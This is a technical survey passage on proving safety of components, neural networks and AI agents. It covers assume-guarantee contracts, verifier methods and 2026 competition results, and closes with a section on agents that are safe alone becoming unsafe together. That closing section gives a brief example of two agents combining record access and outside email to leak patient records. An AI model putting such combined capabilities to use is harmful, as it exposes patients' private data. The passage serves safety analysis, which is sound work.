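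The table compares the claims by the evidence and computation they require.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% of the recovered set fails, with 99.9% confidence | Random starts with no failure | 688 simulations, for any number of variables |
| At most one in a million fails, with 99.9% confidence | Random starts with no failure | About 6.9 million simulations |
| Every state in a small ball reaches the goal under every permitted disturbance | One simulation and valid Lipschitz constants | About 0.1 seconds per ball with 10 to 12 variables |
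| Every state in the certified set stays safe under a fixed controller, with no disturbance | Proof of the constraint and of staying in the set, plus an exact model | About 2 to 33 minutes on average for training and proof in the 2026 tests, with two to six variables |
| The value error is at most ε₁ + ε₂(T − t) throughout a region | Proof that no point exceeds either bound | 92 minutes for the tightest proof, with two variables and 16 neurons |

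## Writing contracts between components

An engineer can extend region-wide proofs beyond six state variables by proving a property of each component separately and combining the results. A component usually depends on its neighbours, so each proof needs a *contract*, a guarantee about the component's behaviour under stated assumptions about its surroundings. Computer scientists call this method *assume-guarantee reasoning* and first used it mainly to check software.

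### The basic rule

Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, give the simplest rule for two components M₁ and M₂, a safety property P and an assumption A:

1. Show that M₁ satisfies P whenever A holds.
2. Show that M₂ satisfies A.
3. Conclude that M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P.

One example is a car that must stop within three seconds when a traffic light turns red. M₁ is the braking system and the vehicle, and M₂ is a neural network that classifies camera images. The assumption A is that the network reports "red" whenever the light is red. One step checks that M₁ stops in time if A holds, and another checks that M₂ satisfies A. Neither step needs a model of the whole system, and any A that passes both is enough to prove that the car stops in time.

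### Components that depend on each other

In the braking example, only the proof about M₁ relies on the other component's guarantee. In many physical systems, each component affects the other, so each proof assumes the other component's guarantee. This circular reasoning is valid only for some guarantees.

*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) shows the difference with two tiny programs. One repeatedly copies the variable d into c, the other repeatedly copies c into d, and both variables start at 0. If d is always 0, then c is always 0, and if c is always 0, then d is always 0. Together the programs keep both variables at 0. Similarly, c eventually becomes 1 if d does, and d eventually becomes 1 if c does, but together the programs never set either variable to 1.

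The promise "always 0" can fail only at a definite moment, because one variable would have to change first. The program that changed it would have broken its promise while its assumption still held. "Eventually 1" can fail without any such moment. A property that can fail only at a definite moment is called a safety property. Staying out of an unsafe set is a safety property, but reaching a goal with no deadline is not.

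The contract also has to account for the order of events. Under a plain "if A, then G", a component could break its guarantee now and still satisfy the contract if its neighbour broke the assumption later. Abadi and Lamport therefore require the guarantee to hold for at least one step longer than the assumption. The circular argument then becomes an induction over time. All the guarantees hold at the start, and if they hold up to one step, each component's contract ensures that its own guarantee holds at the next, so no component can be the first to break its guarantee.

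Continuous time has no next step, so this induction can break down. Suppose dx/dt = √|y| and dy/dt = √|x|, with both variables starting at 0. Each variable stays at 0 as long as the other does. But x = y = t²/4 also satisfies both equations. On that path, both promises to stay at 0 hold at time 0 and fail at every later time, so neither fails first. *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (2023) warns of such failures when the dynamics are not locally Lipschitz, as here, where the square root is infinitely steep at zero. *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (2024) shows that for systems with both smooth motion and sudden jumps, the plain form of contract is enough for one-way chains, but feedback loops generally need a stronger one.

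### Two coupled components

Consider two components with one variable each, updated once per step:

x₁ becomes 0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂ + w₁

x₂ becomes 0.5x₂ + 0.3x₁ + w₂

The noise terms w₁ and w₂ are at most 0.1 in size. We choose the guarantee |x| ≤ 0.5 for each component. If both guarantees hold now, the next x₁ is at most 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5 in size, and the same calculation bounds x₂. So if both variables start within this bound, they stay within it. No smaller bound would work, because constant noise of 0.1 drives both variables towards 0.5.

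Each check treats the other variable as a disturbance, as in the methods that drop state variables, but here the other component's contract sets the limits on that disturbance. As with split subsystems, the guarantee can fail if the components share a control.

Now change the couplings to +0.6 and −0.6:

x₁ becomes 0.5x₁ + 0.6x₂ + w₁

x₂ becomes 0.5x₂ − 0.6x₁ + w₂

For a shared bound b, the check gives 1.1b + 0.1, which is always larger than b. Separate bounds also fail because the checks require b₁ ≥ 1.2b₂ + 0.2 and b₂ ≥ 1.2b₁ + 0.2, which cannot both hold, so no contract of this form passes the checks.

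Yet the whole system is stable. Without noise, each step turns the point (x₁, x₂) by about 50 degrees and multiplies its distance from the origin by 0.78, the modulus of the eigenvalues 0.5 ± 0.6i. Even with noise, a point that starts within 0.65 of the origin always stays that close.

The contracts fail because they limit only the size of the other variable and ignore the sign of its effect. If both couplings were +0.6, the checks would be the same, but that system really is unstable and can grow by 10 percent per step. A sound method that uses only sizes must therefore reject both systems, so it is not *complete*, meaning it cannot prove every true safety claim.

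An engineer can recover the proof by treating both variables as one larger component, with a disc of radius 0.65 as its promise, or by writing more detailed contracts that keep the sign. After a step without noise, the new x₁² contains the term +0.6x₁x₂ and the new x₂² contains −0.6x₁x₂. These terms cancel when we add the squares, leaving 0.61(x₁² + x₂²).

Some incompleteness is unavoidable if the promises are fixed. In *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete*, Maier studies circular rules that an extra condition makes sound. He shows that if the engineer can check this condition one component at a time, it will sometimes block a true conclusion. Different promises may still give a proof. In *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning*, Namjoshi and Trefler show that several earlier circular rules cannot prove some true properties, and they present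 a rule that is both sound and complete.

### Finding the promises

Păsăreanu and colleagues describe finding suitable assumptions as the main challenge, and say it is usually a difficult manual task. In the first coupled example, we can find them by solving 0.8b + 0.1 ≤ b. In larger systems, the engineer has to understand why the design works in order to find them.

*Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Dardik and Kang, 2025) illustrates this with a protocol for committing a database transaction on several machines, in which no machine may commit while another aborts. The main guarantee is that the coordinator sends "commit" only after every machine has reported that it is ready, and never sends both "commit" and "abort". One proof shows that the coordinator meets this guarantee, and another shows that the machines agree if it does. Each proof uses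 a local invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that no step of the component can break while the component's assumption holds. Together the local invariants form an invariant of the whole system. Dardik and Kang also applied the method, with some manual work, to an industrial protocol at MongoDB that no existing automatic technique for finding invariants could handle. Their rules do not yet allow circular dependence.

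A program can also search for the promises by optimization. *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta, 2020) does this for discrete-time linear systems. Each promise is a zonotope whose generators the program can lengthen or shorten. For each component, the program looks for a controller and measures how far the component's states could extend outside its promised zonotope if its neighbours' states could be anywhere in theirs. If these distances sum to zero, each component can keep its promise as long as its neighbours keep theirs. The sum is a convex function of the adjustable lengths, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

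In the first coupled example, each overhang is 0.1 − 0.2b until b reaches 0.5, and zero for larger b. With couplings of +0.6 and −0.6, each overhang is 0.1 + 0.1b, which never falls below 0.1, so the search fails even though the system is safe.

Ghasemi and colleagues tested the method on random networks of components with two variables each. They compared one large optimization problem with a separate problem for each component:

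| State variables | Coupling strength | One large problem | Separate problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.1 | 192 s | 0.64 s |
| 100 | 0.1 | 961 s | 3.6 s |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | Timed out | 27 s |
| 20,000 | 0.00001 | Timed out | 217 s |

The times exclude setting up the optimization problems. Ghasemi and colleagues also reduced the coupling as the networks grew, because otherwise the search might have found no valid contracts. A rough estimate from their formula suggests that the combined effect of a component's neighbours could reach about 0.5 with 100 variables but only 0.01 with 20,000, compared with noise of up to 0.2. The largest test therefore shows that the computation scales, but its components hardly affect one another.

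A third approach is to learn the promises from a verifier's counterexamples, much as CARe trains its network. Researchers first did this for finite-state systems and have since extended the method to some probabilistic and hybrid systems. In the first coupled example, a program might begin with b = 0.1. The verifier finds that x₁ can reach 0.18, so the program raises b to 0.18, then to 0.244, and so on. These values approach 0.5 but never reach it, so the program eventually has to round up. With couplings of +0.6 and −0.6, the bound grows without limit. After five revisions it is 0.77, although a system that starts at the origin never goes beyond 0.65. The later counterexamples describe behaviour that the contracts allow but the real system cannot produce.

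### Contracts that certify stability

A contract can also describe how a component responds to its input over time. A *Lyapunov function* gives each state a number, similar to an energy, that is zero at the resting state and positive elsewhere. If the number keeps falling towards zero, the system returns to rest. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) uses a version for components with inputs, in which only the input can make the number rise.

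For example, take a component with dx/dt = −x + a, where a is its input, and let its energy be x². The energy changes at a rate of at most a² − x². Suppose x drives a second component, dy/dt = −y + 0.5x, whose energy y² changes at a rate of at most 0.25x² − y². The total energy changes at a rate of at most a² − 0.75x² − y², so it falls whenever |x| or |y| is larger than about 1.2|a|.

If the second component received x at full strength, its allowance of x² would cancel the first component's loss of x². The bound on the total would then be a² − y², which doesn't limit x. Capucci and Myers require "enough slack" to exclude such cases. Here, giving the second energy half the weight restores the slack, so the failure came from the choice of functions.

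The framework covers general wiring diagrams, but the paper leaves practical implementations to future work. In these stability certificates, each component's assumption depends on the component's input and not on its state, so it cannot include a term such as 0.6x₁x₂, which the second coupled example needs.

### When one component is a neural network

For the braking car, an engineer would have to prove that the network recognizes every red light. Nobody has a formula for all images of red lights, so Păsăreanu and colleagues look for smaller regions of input where they can prove what the network will output. Their method groups training examples that are close together and have the same label. For each group, a solver then tries to prove that the network gives the group's label to every input in the surrounding region. The regions where the proof succeeds become the network's contract.

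The region analysis had been tested on ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones whose networks each have five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. It proved 125 regions completely safe and ruled out particular wrong answers in another 52. One region included every point whose five rescaled inputs differed from those at its centre by a total of at most 0.28. If each rescaled input covers a range of length 1, this region fills at most 0.05 percent of the input space, and 177 regions of that size would fill at most about 8 percent.

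The contract guarantees nothing outside these regions, so Păsăreanu and colleagues propose a run-time guard that detects other inputs and switches to a fail-safe action. Their braking system was an illustration, and they did not verify a working car.

An engineer can also accept a contract that holds with a certain probability. *ScenicProver* (2025) defines that probability as the chance that a run of the system satisfies "if the assumption holds, so does the guarantee". If two contracts each hold in 99 percent of runs, both hold in at least 98 percent. But a run that violates the assumption counts as satisfying the contract. If the assumption fails in 90 percent of runs, the contract holds in at least 90 percent even if the component never meets its guarantee, so the engineer also needs to know how often the assumption holds.

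### Splitting a proof between two programs

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, prove contracts that cover a network's whole operating range. Their language, Vehicle, connects a network verifier, which searches for inputs that break a property, with a theorem prover, which checks a human-guided proof step by step. If N is the network, S the ordinary software, W the physical world and Φ the safety property, they prove two statements:

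ψ(N)

for every function f, if ψ(f) then Φ(W(S(f)))

Here ψ is the contract. The network verifier proves the first statement, and the theorem prover checks the second. The network's weights don't appear in the second statement, so only the first has to be proved again after retraining.

One example from Daggitt and colleagues is a car in a crosswind. The wind can shift by at most 1 unit per time step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. The contract requires that whenever the last two readings are both within 3.25 of zero, the network's output differs by less than 1.25 from the previous reading minus twice the current one. The readings stay in that range only because the network has steered correctly so far, and induction over time again resolves this circularity. They proved in four theorem provers that the car never leaves the road, however long it drives.

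The second example is a device that gives repeated doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. A network chooses each dose from the drug concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The network's contract requires that the current concentration plus the highest concentration the new dose alone could cause not exceed the safe limit. The proof also requires enough time between doses for each one to pass its peak. Earlier doses are then wearing off when a new one is given, so the total stays within the limit after any number of doses.

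The network has hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons and about 9,000 weights. The verifier Marabou proved that the network satisfies the contract, and a proof of about 1,200 lines in the theorem prover Rocq showed that the contract implies safety for unlimited time. According to Daggitt and colleagues, tools that analyse the network and the physical system together rarely cover more than a few hundred time steps.

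The model treats the body as a single volume of blood and gives the network the exact modelled concentration. A real device would have to measure the concentration, and the proof, unlike the car's, does not allow for measurement error.

### What the combined proof has to trust

The Rocq proof takes Marabou's result as an axiom without checking it, so an error in Marabou could make the final theorem false. Daggitt and colleagues suggest that network verifiers could in future produce proofs that a theorem prover can check.

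The engineer also has to trust the Vehicle compiler, which translates the contract once for Marabou and once for Rocq. If the two translations differed in meaning, both halves of the proof could be correct and the conclusion still false. Daggitt and colleagues consider this unlikely because Vehicle's language was kept small on purpose. Vehicle also stores a hash of the network file that Marabou verified, so that changes to the network can be detected. The links to Rocq and Agda use this hash, but the links to Isabelle/HOL and Imandra do not yet.

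Even if the translation is correct, a number can have different meanings in different components. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) warns that contracts are not enough if the interface between components changes the meaning of the information they exchange. For example, if a network gives a dose in milligrams per kilogram and the pump software reads it as milligrams, the patient will receive the wrong dose even though both components can satisfy their written contracts.

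## Verifying a large neural network in pieces

The proof for the antibiotic device in the last section relied on the network verifier Marabou. Given a network f, a region X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, a verifier tries to prove that

f(x) is in Y for every x in X

The most common version is *local robustness* in image classification. X contains every image whose pixel values each differ from a given photograph's by at most ε. The verifier has to show that f_c(x) − f_i(x) is positive for every image x in X and every wrong class i, where f_c and f_i are the network's scores for the correct class and for class i.

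Verifying a neural network is a forward reachability problem with layers in place of time steps. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, adds constants and, in the most common design, applies the ReLU function, max(0, z), to each result z. The matrix adds little difficulty, but the bend in the ReLU makes exact verification NP-complete, so the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network, as *Learning to Split* (2025) explains.

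### Bounds passed from layer to layer

The simplest verifier, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper limit for every unit. For example, if a lies between 0 and 1 and b between 0 and 2, then z = 2a − 3b + 1 lies between −5 and 3, and relu(z) between 0 and 3. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice. The limits are sound but can be very loose, because the intervals don't capture how units vary together.

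A network with two hidden units shows the problem. Both units receive the same input x and compute relu(x), and the output is their difference:

y = relu(x) − relu(x)

For x between −1 and 1, the output y is always 0. Interval analysis bounds each unit separately between 0 and 1, so it bounds y only between −1 and 1. That range allows for one unit being 1 while the other is 0, which can't happen. The wrapping effect also comes from ignoring how variables depend on each other.

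Linear bounds preserve part of the connection by limiting each unit with a linear function of the network's inputs. Suppose earlier layers guarantee that z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the unit is on and its output is exactly z. If u is at most 0, the unit is off and its output is 0. If l is negative and u positive, the unit is *unstable*, meaning that it may be on or off within the region. Its output h then satisfies

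max(0, z) ≤ h ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

On a graph of h against z, these limits enclose a triangle, and the true outputs lie on two of its sides. The triangle is tallest at z = 0, where its height is −lu/(u − l). Doubling the range of z doubles this height, so loose bounds in one layer lead to looser bounds in the next.

CROWN, the method behind the leading verifiers, replaces the bent lower limit with a single line, h ≥ az, where the slope a lies between 0 and 1. CROWN starts from the output, written as a weighted sum of the last layer's units, and replaces each unit with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its weight. It repeats this layer by layer, moving backward, until only the network's inputs remain. An extension, α-CROWN, also searches for the best slopes.

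In the example, l is −1 and u is 1, so the upper line is (x + 1)/2 and

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − ax

With a = ½, the right-hand side is ½ for every x. By symmetry, y is at least −½, so linear bounds halve the width of the interval. Any other slope gives a looser bound.

### Splitting and its price

If we split the region at x = 0, both units are on in the right half, so the linear bounds give y = x − x = 0. In the left half both units are off, and y is again 0. The same split doesn't tighten the overall interval bound on y, because each unit still ranges from 0 to 1 in the right half.

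| Method | Computed range of y (the truth is 0) |
|---|---|
| Intervals | −1 to 1 |
| Linear bounds with slope a = 0 | −1 to 1 |
| Linear bounds with the best slope, a = ½ | −½ to ½ |
| The full triangle for each unit | −½ to ½ |
| Intervals after splitting at 0 | −1 to 1 |
| Linear bounds after splitting at 0 | 0 |

Verifiers automate this with *branch and bound*:

1. Compute linear bounds over the whole region. If they prove the property, stop.
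2. Search for a counterexample, usually by changing the input in small steps that make the output worse. If the search finds one, stop.
3. Choose an unstable unit and create two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off.
4. Bound each case separately, discard the cases that pass, and split the rest again.

For ReLU networks, a verifier that continues until no unstable units remain can give an exact answer, apart from rounding error. But 20 unstable units can produce 2²⁰ cases, or about a million. At a millisecond per case, these would take 17 minutes to check, and the cases from 40 unstable units would take 35 years. The running time grows exponentially with the number of unstable units, rather than with the number of state variables as it does for a grid.

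A million is the worst case. In the two-unit example, only two of the four on-off patterns can occur, because both units switch at the same point. More generally, each unit in the first layer switches along a flat surface in the input space. Twenty such surfaces divide a one-dimensional input space into at most 21 pieces and a five-dimensional one into at most 21,700. They can produce the full million only when there are 20 or more inputs. Splitting the input ranges is therefore often better than splitting the units when a network has few inputs. The French verifier PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and units on large ReLU networks.

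Better bounds also let the verifier discard cases sooner. *CLIP-and-Verify* (Zhou et al., 2025) uses the linear bounds to cut away parts of each case that cannot contain a violation. On some problems this removed 96 percent of the cases, a 25-fold reduction. But each additional unstable unit doubles the number of cases in a complete tree, so four or five more would cancel that reduction.

For networks with activation functions built from Bernstein polynomials, *BernBRS* (2026) reduces the number of cases created at each split. It divides the first neuron's range into low, middle and high parts, then divides each subsequent neuron's range in the same way, but only where all the previous neurons are in their middle parts. For p neurons, this gives at most 2p + 1 cases, compared with 3ᵖ if every range were divided independently. For ten neurons, that is 21 cases instead of 59,049. The cases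 still cover every input, so the result stays sound, but neurons that a case leaves undivided may need splitting later.

### The limit on treating units one at a time

In the table, the full triangle does no better than a single well-chosen line. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed that this limit is general in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. Many fast verifiers of the time replaced each activation function with a convex enclosure such as the triangle, while others used the problem's dual, an equivalent optimization over multipliers. Salman and colleagues proved that, for common activation functions, both approaches have the same best possible result, the one given by the tightest convex enclosure of each activation separately.

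They then computed that best result for a range of image classifiers, using more than 22 years of processor time. The smallest change that an attack could use to alter an image's classification was consistently 1.5 to 5 times the largest change that the method could prove harmless. The optimal enclosure closed only a little of the gap left by a much faster existing method. An attack can miss a smaller harmful change, so this gap alone doesn't prove that the bounds are loose. But Salman and colleagues also had some exact values for the share of images that a network gets wrong under attack, and the optimal enclosure's bounds were still far from them.

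A verifier can overcome the barrier by enclosing several units together. In the two-unit example, the outputs h₁ and h₂ are always equal, so the smallest convex set that contains every possible combination of x, h₁ and h₂ lies in the plane h₁ = h₂. A verifier that uses this joint set finds y = 0 without splitting. Choosing which units to combine is difficult, since 1,000 unstable units form about half a million pairs.

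*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the barrier with a tighter enclosure than the triangle, while still treating each unit separately. The triangle relates a unit's output only to z, the weighted sum of its inputs, whereas the tighter enclosure relates the output to the individual inputs that make up z. A fast verifier built on this enclosure outperformed the best possible method limited to triangles. The enclosure can't help in the two-unit example, because each unit there has only one input.

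Branch and bound avoids the limit because a unit known to be on or off needs no enclosure. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with linear bounds that account for the splits already made, and adds inequalities called cutting planes to tighten the bounds.

### What verifiers can prove in 2026

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition has compared verifiers every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools, all run on rented machines of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 problems on 467 networks. α,β-CROWN won by solving 3,164 problems (94 percent). It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182.

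Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 problems. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and computes CROWN bounds without splitting solved 1,551 problems, so nearly half of the test set did not need the more advanced methods. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that α,β-CROWN again won that year, solving 2,575 problems. The selection of problems changed between the two years, so the totals don't measure progress.

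The problems vary widely in size and in what the verifier has to prove:

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | The safe set obeys the constraint and the system stays in it, for every state in a bounded region |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a box of sentence encodings gets the label "positive" |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice is acceptable throughout a region of five inputs |
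| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The class stays the same if every pixel value changes by up to 1/255 |
| Generator of road images | 500,000–68 million | The distance to the car in the image matches the requested distance |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | The class stays the same when between one and all of the pixels change |

The first row contains the certificates described earlier, by Yang and colleagues, for systems with two to six state variables. They are among the smallest networks in the competition, but their property covers a whole state space. For VGG16, the largest network, each property covers only small changes to one image.

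The 94 percent success rate may not hold for the networks people use. Participants propose the problems and vote on which ones enter the main track, and the proposers often simplify a network first. For example, the vision transformers have two or three layers and three attention heads, and their designers replaced layer normalization, a standard part of transformers, with a simpler operation. These transformers classify only about 60 percent of unaltered test images correctly. However, the designers also made the benchmark harder by removing problems that a basic method could already solve.

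Of the networks in the competition, the sentence classifier comes closest to a language model. It judges, for instance, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. A language model first converts the sentence into numbers, and a small network with 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 units then classifies it. The verifier checks only the small network, for inputs within a box around the encodings of a sentence and its generated rewordings. A rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box. The proof also depends on the language model's encoding, which no one has verified.

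Developers can make larger networks easier to verify by training them for that purpose, but some proofs remain expensive. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers in this way and gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness problems. It ran out of time on 5 percent of them. Two classifiers trained for changes of up to 2/255 show a conflict between accuracy and ease of proof:

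| Network | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and proved robust | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider version | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

The wider network is more accurate, but the verifier can guarantee fewer of its answers. Some of the unfinished problems may be robust too.

### When a verifier's answer is not a proof

Some "solved" problems lack a sound proof. SobolBox, one of the competitors, samples a network's outputs, refines the extremes by optimization and reports that a property holds if the range it has found contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". In 2025, the organisers counted 437 of its roughly 1,500 answers as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample when they allowed a tolerance of one millionth in checking counterexamples. Two other competitors, NNV and n2v, include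 methods based on conformal prediction, which give only probabilistic guarantees.

Verifiers designed to produce proofs can also contain bugs. In 2026, the organisers recorded one incorrect answer or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for Agate, a new tool whose developer had introduced a late bug in how it reports counterexamples. A wrong answer loses as many points as 15 correct answers earn. But the organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. Some test sets therefore include problems with known answers, some of which have hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss.

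Rounding creates a further gap, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while the network runs in finite-precision arithmetic. The 2025 organisers found inputs that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. For 2026 they specified a reference version of the software that runs the networks, which makes the results reproducible but doesn't remove the discrepancy. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require the checkable proofs that Daggitt and colleagues also suggested.

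### Cutting a network into blocks

A verifier can run out of memory on a large network before it runs out of time. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by cutting the network into consecutive blocks and writing a contract for each junction. Information flows only forwards, so the basic rule from the last section is enough. With two blocks, the first must map X into some set I, and the second must map I into Y.

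Their program, CoVeNN, uses an existing verifier for each block and a box for each set I:

1. Cut the network, preferably where few values pass from one layer to the next.
2. Compute a rough box around the outputs of each block, and try to prove the property from the last one.
3. If that fails, estimate the range that each block's outputs actually reach. Guess a box between this range and the rough one.
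4. Ask the verifier to prove the guess. If it can prove only a somewhat larger box, use that one.
5. Pass the improved boxes forwards and try the last block again, for up to four rounds.

In an example from the paper, the rough box allows two intermediate values to range from −5 to 5 and from −10 to 10. The estimated ranges are −2 to 2 and −4 to 4. CoVeNN tries −3 to 3 and −5 to 5, but the verifier can guarantee only −4 to 4 and −7 to 7. These guaranteed ranges are still tight enough to prove the property. Every box used in the final argument is proved, so a bad guess wastes time but doesn't make the result unsound.

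In the version submitted for review, Duong and colleagues tested 140 robustness properties on seven networks, using a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory:

| Method | Properties proved, out of 140 |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN on the whole network | 11 |
| NeuralSAT on the whole network | 14 |
| CoVeNN with NeuralSAT, without steps 3 to 5 | 45 |
| CoVeNN with α,β-CROWN | 59 |
| CoVeNN with NeuralSAT | 95 |

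The largest network had 110 layers, about a million neurons and 706,000 parameters. Neither verifier could prove any of the 20 properties for the whole network, but CoVeNN proved 13 of them by splitting it into three blocks. Duong and colleagues suggest that α,β-CROWN did worse as CoVeNN's underlying verifier partly because some of its optimizations don't support a layer type used in three of the networks.

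Cutting a network can also prevent a proof. If we cut the two-unit example just after its hidden units, the tightest box lets each unit range from 0 to 1. The second block subtracts one unit from the other, so the contract guarantees only that y lies between −1 and 1. Steps 3 to 5 can't help, because no smaller box is valid. The contract would have to state that the two units are equal, just as the coupled components in the last section needed a contract that kept the sign of their interaction. CoVeNN returns "unknown" when no box is enough, and it never reports a counterexample.

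### Proofs that use the network's mechanism

Bound propagation treats a network as an arbitrary collection of weights. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of how those weights carry out a task, and an accurate account of the mechanism may allow a shorter proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tests this idea on small transformers whose task is to output the largest of K numbers.

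The proofs concern accuracy over all possible inputs. The simplest proof runs the model on every input and counts the correct answers. If each of the K positions can hold 64 different numbers and K is 4, this takes 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, runs. This method gives the exact accuracy, but each extra position multiplies the number of runs by 64.

An explanation of how the network works can reduce the number of cases a proof must check. A transformer can solve this task by giving most of its attention to the largest number and copying that number to the output. A proof based on this explanation can compare the attention given to each pair of numbers, which takes only 64², or 4,096, comparisons for any K. It must then bound the effect of the attention given to smaller numbers and check that the copying step works. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general design as a verifier program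 that takes the model's weights and an explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. If the explanation is wrong, the guarantee becomes weak but not false, because the program still has to bound whatever the explanation leaves out.

Each proof therefore has a length, measured by the computation it needs, and a tightness, measured by how close the guaranteed accuracy comes to the true one. Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that more understanding gives shorter proofs, and that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds. But they couldn't greatly shorten the part of the proof about copying. Their models had one layer of attention, with no layer normalization and none of the ReLU-style layers that hold most of the weights in a large transformer. Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) have continued this work.

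The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call "compounding structureless errors". A network's weights only approximately match an explanation of how it works, and the remainder looks like noise. A sound proof must cover the case where all these small errors push the answer in the same harmful direction. With 1,000 errors of at most 0.01 each, the worst total is 10, whereas independent errors with random signs would typically add up to about 0.3 or less. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could estimate the typical case instead. That would give a tighter figure, but not a sound bound.

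*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) combines an explanation with set propagation. Researchers often identify what an attention head does from a single input, and this method tries to prove that the finding also holds for nearby inputs. To check which word a head attends to most, it compares the scores before the softmax, the function that turns scores into attention weights. The softmax doesn't change the order of the scores, so skipping it avoids one source of looseness. The method is designed for models on the scale of BERT-tiny and GPT-2. The shapes it uses to enclose inputs can fit a set of paraphrases more closely than a ball can, and on BERT-tiny they revealed differences between attention heads that a ball-shaped region hid. The resulting certificate describes one part of the model's computation and doesn't guarantee that the model's answer is acceptable.

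Other work addresses the operations that make transformers harder to bound than ReLU networks. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) optimizes the softmax exactly to get tighter bounds, and *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) uses ReLUs to refine its approximations.

### How far this is from a frontier language model

The leading AI companies don't publish the sizes of their models, but Kimi K2, an open-weight language model released by the Chinese company Moonshot in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16, 1.4 million times as many as the largest network in the CoVeNN tests, and 13 million times as many as the larger of the competition's two vision transformers. Parameter counts are only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify, because the number of unstable units and the size of the input region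 matter more. Both tend to be much larger when verifying a useful property of a language model.

Local robustness covers only the inputs inside its region, and adding more regions doesn't help much. The vision transformers take images with 3,072 pixel values. A region that allows each value to change by 1/255 covers three of the 256 possible levels for each value, so covering every possible image would take more than 10⁵⁹⁰⁰ regions. Language models have the same problem. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens, and two prompts that differ by a single "not" may need opposite answers.

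A language model also feeds each token it produces back in as input. A proof about one pass through the network covers only the next token. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 passes, and bounds that loosen at each pass would soon become useless. Even a verifier that could handle this would need a definition of the acceptable set Y. For an image classifier, Y is a set of inequalities between scores. Nobody has a comparable formula for identifying answers that would help someone carry out an attack.

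## Whether AI agents that are safe alone are safe together

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model behaves acceptably, so developers test it. They usually test a single *agent*, a model that acts through tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Once deployed, that agent may work alongside dozens of others that share its files, budget and messages. The test results apply to the group only if working with other agents doesn't change anything that matters for safety.

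Agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together for three reasons. They may have abilities that are harmless separately but dangerous in combination. They may draw on a resource that is large enough for any one of them but not for all. An agent may also behave differently when it can see what others do or leave a problem to them. Contracts between agents could exclude many dangerous combinations and resource conflicts, but they can do much less about changed behaviour.

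### Abilities that combine

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives an example with only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden. A single rule connects them:

u₁ and u₂ together give f

Neither an agent with only u₁ nor an agent with only u₂ can obtain f, but the two agents together can. For instance, u₁ might be the ability to read a hospital's patient records, u₂ the ability to send email to outside addresses, and f the ability to leak the records.

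For a larger system, an engineer lists all the capabilities and all the rules of this kind. The *closure* cl(A) of a set A contains everything an agent with the capabilities in A can obtain. To compute it, a program starts with A, adds the result of every rule whose conditions are all present, and repeats until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. Spera proves that two sets can each be safe while their union is unsafe.

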